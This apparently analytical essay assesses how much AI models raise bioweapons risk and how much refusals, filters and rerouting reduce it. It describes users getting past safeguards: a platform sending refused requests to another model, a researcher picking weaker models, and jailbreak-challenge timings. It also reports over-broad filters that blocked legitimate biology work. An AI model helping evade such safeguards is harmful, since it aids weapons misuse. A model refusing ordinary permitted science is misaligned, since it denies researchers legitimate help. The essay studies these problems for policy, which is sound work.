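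Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial of trained biologists. Chan and colleagues mention that junior researchers carried out successful gene-editing experiments with CRISPR-GPT, a system that uses a language model to plan such work, but they mention no comparison group. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. That is some reason to expect modest gains, though the finding concerns ordinary research and doesn't come from a controlled comparison. SecureBio, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, calls controlled uplift studies of scientists essential and says it is working in this area.

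Records from the Active Site trial offer indirect evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, on the cloning task, wrong choices of materials or method accounted for more of the model users' failures than poor hands-on work did. A trained biologist would probably avoid many of the hands-on failures, and a better model could prevent many of the wrong choices, so each might make up for what the other lacks. But a trained biologist would probably have chosen correctly without a model, in which case the uplift on this task would be small even if the success rate was high. People attempting something just outside their own field probably have the most to gain.

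### How much does hands-on skill protect us?

Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, makes the popular case that tacit knowledge is a real barrier. Biologists learn by apprenticeship, as surgeons and plumbers do. A written protocol may say to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample, the equipment and how long it has been sitting out. Someone working in a garage might lose cultures for weeks without finding out why. Aum Shinrikyo had specialists and an estimated $1 billion, but nobody was harmed when it sprayed what it thought was a deadly agent from a rooftop.

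A reader with experience of handling DNA commented on the essay that this exaggerates the difficulty. The reader said that basic coordination and some practice are enough for most of the work, and that first-year courses teach many of the measurements. The reader also attributed Aum's failure to "freakish incompetence" that another group might not repeat.

Most of the novices in the Active Site study learned to handle small volumes and grow cells without a teacher, so its results are closer to the reader's view on individual skills. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory, which a person in a garage would not have.

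Jia and colleagues think the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn, by their estimate |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
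| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that basic laboratory skills are real barriers for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only those skills. They say training material is easy to find and many of the protocols tolerate mistakes. To show that ordinary people can learn the skills, they cite the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an international contest in engineering organisms, every year. This evidence is weakened by the fact that iGEM teams usually have instructors and a laboratory. The claim about the simplest route matters more, but it is hard to check in public because describing the route would be dangerous.

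The strongest case on the other side is *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that tacit knowledge is much more than a set of techniques one person can practise. Some of it belongs to an individual, who may not be aware of it. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up, and some is in the way an organisation works, so no single person can have all of it.

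The main example is a Soviet weapon designed at one institute and produced at a factory elsewhere. The factory received detailed protocols and samples, but production took five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that avoiding detection makes it harder for secret groups to learn, and that most assessments cover only the first stage of making a weapon.

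This argument is convincing about large weapons programmes, but it applies less clearly to the simplest route that Jia and colleagues have in mind, which presumably doesn't involve reproducing an existing industrial process. The two sides are partly arguing about different projects, since the simplest route is closer to the three-step row of the invented table and a large programme is closer to the ten-step row. The Active Site trial suggests that even a short sequence is much harder than its parts, because very few of the novices completed all three core tasks.

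Even if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the argument is reassuring mostly about novices. Part of it is that people without some knowledge of the field can't judge whether a model's advice is correct. Experts can judge it better, although they would still have to test it in the laboratory. Someone with years of laboratory practice, and perhaps a team, already has much of what a model can't supply.

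Automation may also make hands-on skill less scarce. Chan and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which a robot correctly assembled pieces of DNA by following scripts written by an OpenAI model. Olvera expects automation to eventually reduce the need for this skill but notes that today's systems need experts to calibrate them for each new job.

### Scientists using Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. These cases are evidence of what trained people actually ask a model to do, and no trial provides such evidence.

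In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military institute, would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had also built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer was back within days.

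Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals, using two of Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimated that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model would have given.

The filters did not stop the other three. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The other two worked on toxins, largely with medical aims, and one asked Claude to keep the agents' identity vague in progress reports. Anthropic says the toxin work went largely unimpeded by design, because it had built the filter to keep novices away from information about known weapons.

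Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and reported no weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), says it is impossible to determine whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. Military institutes also study diseases that threaten their own troops. Koblentz says that getting around Anthropic's access controls could be a sign of secrecy, or simply of scientists trying to get the best tools for their work.

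The cases do not measure uplift, because nobody knows what these scientists would have done without Claude. Even the finding that Claude gave limited help in the bird and mammal work is Anthropic's judgement from reading the conversations. Anthropic also picked the cases as notable examples. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Since all five cases involved people getting around regional restrictions, they provide no evidence about trained users who break no access rules.

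### Judging users by how much they seem to know

A model that refused people who sound like beginners and answered people who sound like professionals would mostly turn away students and curious people. It would also answer a trained person who wanted to cause harm, because that person would ask fluent, specific questions. The rule has some appeal because beginners have less obvious need for advanced laboratory advice and professionals seem to need the help less.

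Anthropic similarly argues that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones can make their requests look like ordinary research. Some may not know that their work has a harmful purpose. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet programme Biopreparat believed their work was basic or defensive research.

Content-based filters did better on subjects Anthropic had designed them for. They stopped the grant application in the first case and kept the researcher in the second on weaker models, although both users were professionals. Extending these filters to everything a trained attacker might ask would block a lot of medical work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of scientists who can't study a treatment for a disease without producing the dangerous compounds that cause it.

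Koblentz would judge a research project by the scientist's publications, the institution, the funding and other evidence about the country's weapons work. Little of this evidence appears in a conversation with a model, which is why Anthropic wants checks on accounts and institutions for its most capable biology models. Such checks can establish that a user is a working scientist, but several people in the five cases apparently were working scientists at real institutions. The researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would presumably have passed them too. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders are a distinct risk because they can get past verification and monitoring.

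## How far does uplift raise the chance of an attack?

An uplift trial recruits people to attempt a task, whereas an attack requires someone who wants to carry one out, makes a workable plan, obtains materials and equipment, produces the agent, and releases it so that it does harm. This sequence is called the threat chain. Every step must succeed, so how much uplift at one step changes the chance of an attack depends on all the others.

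### Multiplying the steps

The expected number of attacks per year is a product:

- Attacks per year = attempts per year × p(plan) × p(acquisition) × p(production) × p(release)

The number of attempts represents intent. Each p is the chance that a person who reaches a step completes it. The numbers below are invented, and the language model in the example helps only with production.

| Step (invented numbers) | Without a model | With a model |
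|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Workable plan | 50% | 50% |
| Acquisition | 40% | 40% |
| Production | 5% | 10% |
| Release | 50% | 50% |
| Attacks per year | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Without the model, someone attempts an attack every five years, and each attempt has a 1-in-200 chance of success, so an attack succeeds about once in 1,000 years. Doubling the chance of success at the production step doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, so an attack succeeds about once in 500 years.

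A model can make a large difference even if it helps with only one step out of many, though people often argue otherwise. Adding more difficult steps to the table would shrink both totals, but one would still be double the other. The effect is limited by how much room a step has for improvement. Perfect help with planning could at most double the total here, because half the plans already work, while perfect help with production would multiply it by 20.

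Small gains also compound. If a model raised the chance of success at each of the four steps by a quarter, an attack would become 2.4 times as likely (1.25⁴), although the success rate for production would rise only from 5% to 6.25%. A trial would need about 5,300 people per group to detect that change in production reliably.

### When the steps depend on one another

The doubling in the table assumes that the other success rates stay the same, which they may not. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, of whom 100 are highly capable. Without a model, 50 people manage production, all of them highly capable, and 25 of those also manage everything else, which makes 25 attacks. If a model helps 50 of the less capable people manage production, production successes double to 100. But if each of these 50 people has only a 2% chance of managing everything else, they add one attack on average, and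 the total rises from 25 to 26.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives people who succeed in the laboratory without help better odds at the practical steps than the average person with the same degree (*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, 2025). His reason is that they are probably unusually able or determined. People who succeed only because a model helped them have not shown the same ability, so their odds are probably lower unless the model also helps with the practical steps.

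### More attempts

A model can also increase the number of people who try. Someone who thought an attack was hopeless might attempt one if they believed a chatbot could guide them. In the table, an increase from one attempt to two every five years would double the number of attacks even if the model's advice didn't help. If attempts and production success both doubled, attacks would quadruple. Uplift trials can't detect extra attempts because researchers recruit the participants and assign their tasks.

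Uplift, measured as a risk ratio, is also smaller when one person can try the same step repeatedly. If tries are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If uplift doubles the chance per try to 10%, the chance over ten tries is 65%, so the risk ratio falls from 2 for a single try to 1.6 for ten.

But most people are not that persistent. Righetti estimates from terrorism cases and a survey that about a third of lone attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. A model might therefore add more risk by getting beginners to a result before they give up than by improving the odds of the few who would have kept going anyway.

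### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti has quantified each step leading to one kind of attack, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He compares today's risk with a scenario in which a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to rebuild a known virus within three months. In this scenario, AI also helps them write attack plans that experts rate as satisfactory, a standard that no team in RAND's 2024 study reached.

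The table shows his central estimates, before and after. The last column, the share of the total risk, is a calculation from those estimates.

| Group | People worldwide | Could succeed in a laboratory | Would try, per million per year | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 74% → 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 19% → 60% |
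| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 6% → 18% |

In Righetti's estimates, the number of people who could carry out the technical and practical work rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he thinks are much less likely to try than PhD biologists. The sevenfold figure depends partly on his assumption that people without PhDs become twice as willing to try once they know that AI can help. Without that assumption, the rise is about fourfold.

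These estimates are rough. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year for today's risk and 0.15% to 13% for the scenario. His estimate of how many people would try is especially weak, because he had to infer it from events such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. He asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to review his work, and the specialists' median estimate rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

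The scenario also goes well beyond what anyone has measured. In the Active Site trial, the pooled estimate for mid-2025 models was about 2 extra successes per 100 novices, on three separate tasks that are easier than the whole job.

### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the Active Site trial. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results and to estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The survey counted an outbreak as large if it would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the trial's results.

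The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. The actual figures were 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with models. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but knowing the laboratory work evidently didn't help much in predicting how beginners would do.

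The median forecast for the outbreak was 0.3% before the results and 0.2% afterwards. Parry and colleagues report that 26 of the 65 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and 9 raised theirs, although they write in their summary that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates.

The forecasters also considered hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models.

| Novices who succeed with models | Median chance of a large outbreak |
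|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% (against 5% without models) | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The forecasters expected a fivefold laboratory effect to go with roughly a doubling of the outbreak risk, possibly because they thought most of the risk had nothing to do with novices. A simple rule of 0.2%, plus 0.02% for every percentage point of novices who succeed, fits the table quite well, giving 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. Under this rule, about two-thirds of the 0.3% comes from other sources and stays the same, so a fivefold laboratory effect multiplies only the remaining third. Nobody in the survey proposed this rule, and medians of different answers need not be consistent with one another, but it matches the question's wording. "Human-caused" included accidental releases as well as attacks, and an uplift trial with novices doesn't measure how often professional laboratories have leaks.

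The forecasts are opinions, and they varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for the outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the forecasts had become more accurate.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile with one another. Before the trial, the typical forecaster expected 27% of novices with models to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded, forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7%. They may have seen a sudden jump between the two trials as a sign that models were improving fast, or the question may have prompted them to raise their estimates.

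In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored most individual virologists on such a test, yet the median in the later survey was still 0.3%. The two groups differed, and a high test score was only one of the conditions, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that people may change their estimates less than they predict.

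The survey's questions about future trials covered only novices. If trained people are the greater danger, the forecasts leave out the uplift that matters most. Forecasters also expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices using models would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that had held novices back.

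### How rare attacks have been

Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the AI publication Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*). Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. No terrorist has caused an epidemic.

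This record is only partly reassuring. Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic would be very unlikely if the annual risk were above about 6%. But the chance of fifty such years would be 61% at an annual risk of 1% and 93% at 0.15%, so the record is hardly any help in choosing between Righetti's two scenarios. Waiting for more evidence would not help much either. If models had raised the annual risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, the chance of ten years without a deliberate epidemic would have fallen only from 97% to 93%.

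The record of attempts is a little more informative, but it misses a lot because some plots never become public. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving one toxin in the United States this century, while some specialists he interviewed believed more than ten people a year intended to use it.

American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of these people have attacked anyone. Batalis, quoted in Transformer, says that having the skills doesn't necessarily translate into wanting to use them. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, says most people don't want to do terrorism because "they're busy." The PhD graduates' record is good evidence that intent is rare among people who have the skills. It is less reassuring about people who have the intent but lack the skills, because a model could help them gain those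 skills.

Batalis points out that there have also been too few attacks to tell whether what holds people back is a lack of knowledge or something else. Intent is hard to establish even from a user's own messages, as Anthropic's five misuse cases showed.

### The sceptical case

Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and colleagues made the sceptical case at length in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They examined two ways AI might make an attack more likely. Language models might help people find information and plan, and biological tools (AI models trained on biological data) might help people design something harmful.

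Peppin and colleagues noted that the studies comparing language models with the internet had found no significant uplift. Information is only an early part of the chain of steps leading to an attack, they wrote, and nobody had tested whether better information led to success at the later steps. They considered specialised tools still unreliable and dependent on expert users, so mainly states and other sophisticated groups could misuse them. They concluded that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk, but called it "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility of future risk and asked researchers to analyse the whole chain.

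In 2024, it was reasonable to argue from thin evidence that language models could do little to improve the information step of the threat chain, because the internet had already made information easy to get. That argument has become much weaker since Zhang and colleagues showed that novices did badly with the whole internet available and much better with models.

Later evidence better supports their point about the missing link. In the Active Site trial, which tested it for laboratory work, help from mid-2025 models barely improved finished results. METR notes that the trial covered only one threat model, novices doing basic laboratory work.

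The most outdated assumption is that language models and specialised biological tools can be treated separately. Peppin and colleagues recommended concentrating on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language-model agents, which can write code and complete long tasks, can now operate the specialised tools themselves. That makes the tools easier for novices to use and lets experts test far more designs. In an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

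Righetti's estimate is the kind of whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues asked for, but several of its numbers still come from judgement. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of developing a weapon is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations focus on. The published trials also use different people to test planning and laboratory work, so they can't show whether people who write better plans with a model would also get further in the laboratory.

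## How much uplift does a refusal take away?

A refusal makes an attack less likely only if it withholds help that the person can't get some other way. An unrestricted model adds to what people can do with the internet alone, and the same model with its safeguards on may still add some of that. A developer can credit its refusals only with the difference between these two gains, called the refusal effect. Measuring it requires an internet-only group and a group for each version of the model. Developers' own trials mostly leave out the safeguarded version, and the novice study by Zhang and colleagues left out the unrestricted one.

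### A trial with all three groups

An appendix to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a small trial with 24 participants who had science or engineering backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours, over two or three days, to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied a known workaround developed by an expert tester. Graders with extensive biosecurity experience scored the plans against a rubric.

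People with the unrestricted model did significantly better than people with the safeguarded model or only the internet. The latter two groups scored about the same, with no statistically significant difference. Anthropic does not state the scores in its text.

The study was a demanding test of the safeguards because it gave participants a ready-made way past them. The safeguarded group also had an extra day, to make up for early technical trouble in reaching the model and the tool. It still did no better than people with a search engine, which is good evidence that the safeguards took away much of the model's help with planning.

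The trial may have been too small to show whether the safeguards took away all of the uplift. By the formula used earlier for OpenAI's trial, a comparison of two groups of eight can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. In Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, which had a similar task, the model added 38 points and the reported margins were 13 points. If those margins were standard deviations and scores varied as much in this trial, 1.4 standard deviations would be about 18 points. A safeguarded group that kept 10 of the 38 points would then have differed significantly from the control group only about three times in ten. The difference between the two groups with models is a firmer result, because it doesn't depend on showing that no uplift remained.

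Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It concludes that this workaround made the model's answers much worse, and warns against assuming that other workarounds would do the same. The technical problems may also have hurt the safeguarded group more than the extra day helped, although staff checked that participants could get relevant answers and helped those who reported errors. The trial tested trained refusals and filters together, so we can't tell from it what either would have done alone.

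Anthropic had a good opportunity to repeat the experiment in June 2026, because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with and without extra safeguards. But the trials it describes for that release include no group that used Fable 5. Its conclusion that the new biology filters "significantly reduce the risks" is therefore a judgement. Outsiders can't easily run the comparison. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

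### Why a refusal rate is not a refusal effect

Most of the other evidence counts how often models refuse. Before introducing its 2025 filters, Anthropic ran them on several sets of questions. They blocked all the material from an internal biology uplift trial and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. (Anthropic had not expected them to block the whole test, which leaves out the most hazardous questions.)

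These are high rates, but how much uplift they remove depends on what people do after being refused. A simple approximation is:

- Refusal effect = share of questions blocked × (score with the model − score with the best substitute)

In the novice study, novices scored 27.7% on the virology test with models and 5.1% without, an uplift of 22.6 points. The table shows how many of those points a filter that blocks 72.3% of questions would remove, assuming the blocked questions are as hard as the rest.

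| What a refused novice uses instead | Score on the blocked questions | Points removed, of 22.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5.1% | 16.3 |
| A model that gives half the uplift | 16.4% | 8.2 |
| An equally good model that answers | 27.7% | 0 |

The same filter, with the same refusal rate, can remove most of the uplift or none of it, depending on whether people can turn to other models. Participants in Anthropic's trial were roughly in the top row, because the safeguarded group had one model and no alternative. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were closer to the bottom row, because they could switch between several companies' models.

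Refusal rates also don't measure what is in the answers a model does give. Mahato (2026) tried to measure this in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, using language models as judges. Across 7,200 judgements, none of the judges met the study's preset standard for reliably telling whether an edited answer contained more or less risky information than the original. A model that answers in part, as GPT-5 often does with biology questions, could have a very low refusal rate whether it withholds most of the useful detail or almost none.

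It can also be unclear which safeguard is responsible for a result. Mahato added filters to commercial models and measured how much more often the whole system intervened on dual-use questions than on matching harmless ones. With Claude Opus, the model provider's own refusals accounted for a gap of 55.3 points. One added filter reduced the gap by 4.3 points, and the other left it unchanged. Someone who saw only the final results might have credited the filters with a gap that existed without them. The study had no human participants, and Mahato does not claim that the refusals or filters reduce biological risk.

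### RAND's test of closed and open models

RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of refusals. Lee and colleagues asked four closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and three open-weight models which specialised biology software would suit a given job. Of the 61 questions, 32 were only about what a program can do, and 29 described a project with some degree of risk. Lee and colleagues count both a model's own refusal and a block by an outside filter as a "denial".

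The closed models frequently refused questions about risky projects, and the open-weight models refused much less often. The gap was similar when the models had to run two of the programs themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most requests involving viral proteins, but they usually went ahead with the same kind of task when the protein was harmless.

On that harmless job, the best open-weight models were about as reliable as the closed ones. Lee and colleagues caution that the task was too basic to show which models are better at biological design. Still, if the best closed models had refused, a user would have had a decent chance of getting this job done with an open one.

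The denial rates probably overstate how much help a real user would lose, because the test ended each attempt at the first denial, whereas a person would usually try again or go elsewhere. The answers also weren't always useful, since all seven models did worse on the questions about risky projects even when they were willing to help, with many scores between about 30% and 70%. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many of these errors a user would have caught.

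### What a refused person can use instead

Search engines are a poor substitute for a model's help with troubleshooting, as the novices' score of 5% on the virology test shows. They seem to work better for beginners doing lab work, since models added little to what novices in the Active Site trial could finish with the internet alone.

Some people will get an answer by rewording or splitting their request, so Lee and colleagues call the denials they recorded a "brittle" defence. They did not test how often these methods work. Yuan and colleagues report the same weakness in models trained to refuse according to the user's apparent intent, because users can hide their intent. This is part of their case for judging the answer instead of the intent.

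Another company's model may answer the same question without any rewording. Of the legitimate biology questions Mahato used, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. These questions were harmless, so the results don't show that Gemini would answer dangerous ones. But companies' models differ in what they refuse, and the platform in Anthropic's misuse report could take advantage of that by sending requests that Claude would refuse to another company's model.

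Sometimes the substitute comes from the same company. If Fable 5's new biology filters catch a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the latest Opus model answers instead. In June, Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 56% on the virology test and Opus 4.8, the Opus model at the time, at 47%. Somebody who simply copied the model's answers would therefore score about 9 points lower with Opus, but still far higher than a novice with a search engine. This comparison applies only to questions that Opus's own filters for known weapons let through.

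Open-weight models are the substitute that companies can do least about. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can't take it back or see what people ask it. Users don't necessarily need expensive computers, because hosting services run these models for a fee. Lee and colleagues tested theirs this way.

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability scores on 3 December 2026 and put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of task the models can handle. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a wider gap in cybersecurity.

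These figures aren't for biology, but they allow a rough guess. The best score on the virology test rose from 44% in April 2025 to about 58% in September 2026, or 0.8 points a month. If open models trail by three to seven months in biology too, they would score about 3 to 6 points lower than the best closed model. On this test, a closed model's refusal would take only those points away from someone who can use an open model well.

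This effect is small, but it lasts as open models improve, because closed models improve too. Refusals by the leading companies keep such a person a few months behind the frontier. This delay matters little while models get slightly better each month, but it would matter a great deal if a new model suddenly made a dangerous task feasible for beginners. Governments and laboratories would then have those months to prepare before anyone could download a model that could do the same.

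If even one company released a leading model with weak safeguards or open weights, other companies' refusals would have almost no effect on people who knew about that model.

### What a refusal still costs an attacker

Refusals can be useful even if people can get past them, because doing so takes time and skill that some people don't have, and the attempts leave a record that a company can investigate. There is decent evidence about the time required, some about the skill, and very little about the record.

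The best figures on how long it takes to get past a model's refusals come from a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its filters. Testers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 of them succeeded, but only four got through all eight, and those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more each, with an average of 50. The last question still took each of them at least three more hours, so having a method did not remove the difficulty.

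The answers testers extracted were also worse. They averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions on a rubric that counted specific details, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. Part of that gap is an artefact, because testers moved on to the next question as soon as they reached the passing mark.

An attacker might need more or less time than the testers did. The testers had a grader telling them whether each answer was good enough, which an attacker wouldn't have. But the filters that Anthropic later released were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might be easier to beat. When Anthropic replayed a set of earlier attacks, the new filters caught 98.3% of them and a previous system caught 93.1%, though this is weaker evidence of how the filters would handle attacks nobody has tried yet.

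Fifty hours is a little over a working week. That delay would be a nuisance to someone prepared to spend a year on a weapon, but it might well put off someone acting on impulse. Righetti estimates that most lone attackers give up within a few months anyway, so an early delay could stop more of them than its length suggests, though no trial has tested this.

The evidence about skill is only suggestive. The four successful testers were a little over 1% of those who got past the first question, and Anthropic describes them as skilled, but many of the others may have lost interest. The three-group trial is more relevant to beginners, because its participants didn't have to find a way past the safeguards and still did no better than the control group. Neither exercise shows how many novices would have got past the safeguards by themselves.

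Beginners could also use someone else's public method for getting around refusals. Anthropic forecast that a highly effective one would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Such limited availability would mainly hinder attackers who need help for weeks or months. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little guidance.

That forecast rests partly on how fast Anthropic can repair its filters. In an experiment with about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing, the company trained a new filter on the first half and tried it on the second. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, and building the filter took 30 to 40 minutes. However, the share of harmless questions blocked in a graduate-level biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

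The least measured benefit of refusals is that they help companies monitor for misuse. A person who keeps running into refusals or trying to get past them is easier to notice than one who gets an answer at once. Anthropic has built a system for this, in which slower, more powerful filters review conversations afterwards and contractors watch forums and black markets. The company describes the system but gives no figure for how many attempts it catches.

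Blocked requests can help uncover misuse. In one of Anthropic's misuse cases, a blocked request led the company to a whole platform of users. But nobody can count the cases that this signal missed.

Refusals can also make misuse harder to detect. A company can review the conversations of a suspicious user who stays on its service, and perhaps ban the user or call the police. If refusals are annoying enough, that user may switch to an open-weight model on a private computer, where nobody monitors the conversations.

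## Which refusals do the findings support?

AI companies already refuse, reroute or shorten answers to many biology questions. They had to write the rules for this before anyone had measured how much help users would lose, and the rules have changed several times in 2026.

### What the companies do now

For years Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It began blocking a much wider range when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because it had become worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for dangerous research and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

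Fable 5 therefore launched with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry questions to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Users saw a notice and got their answer from Opus. Anthropic admitted that these safeguards were too broad and said it had prioritized a quick release. It later said the alternative was a delay of weeks or months.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the block by rewriting the rules its biology classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in detail, and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Fable could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and help doctors and nurses with more of their work. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to Opus 5. Anthropic said this left Fable unusable for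 professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic also designed the classifier to catch some questions that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

The biggest change since then is in who can legitimately get around the block. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*, reported on 1 September that Anthropic had begun giving selected American organisations access to Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions, through its Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme was by invitation only, and Anthropic had not published the eligibility criteria. By November, Anthropic had expanded it and was taking applications from organisations doing beneficial biomedical research. Verified users still have safeguards, but more permissive ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps their conversations for 30 days by default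 to check them for misuse.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. For dual-use requests in subjects such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, the models give high-level answers and leave out steps a user could act on. Separate monitors block answers that look unsafe, and people review some cases. OpenAI may suspend the user's account and, in egregious cases, tell the police.

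OpenAI also has more than one level of access for professionals. Vetted organisations can use its ordinary models for legitimate biological work, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Its strongest biology model, GPT-Rosalind, requires a separate application, and OpenAI's *Request access* describes it as a research preview for eligible institutions. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company extended GPT-Rosalind in May 2026 to selected American and allied government bodies with public health or biodefence missions, and offered to sponsor outside developers who build defensive tools.

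Some requests are off limits even to these users. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) excludes the kind that a US executive order defines as dangerous. The exclusion covers planning and troubleshooting this research as well as doing it.

### What the rules cost legitimate users

The companies have published few figures on how often they turn away legitimate questions. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions included a switch to the weaker model. That figure covers all users and all restricted subjects, including cybersecurity. Most people rarely ask about biology, so the average hardly describes the experience of a biologist, who in June would have had most work questions rerouted.

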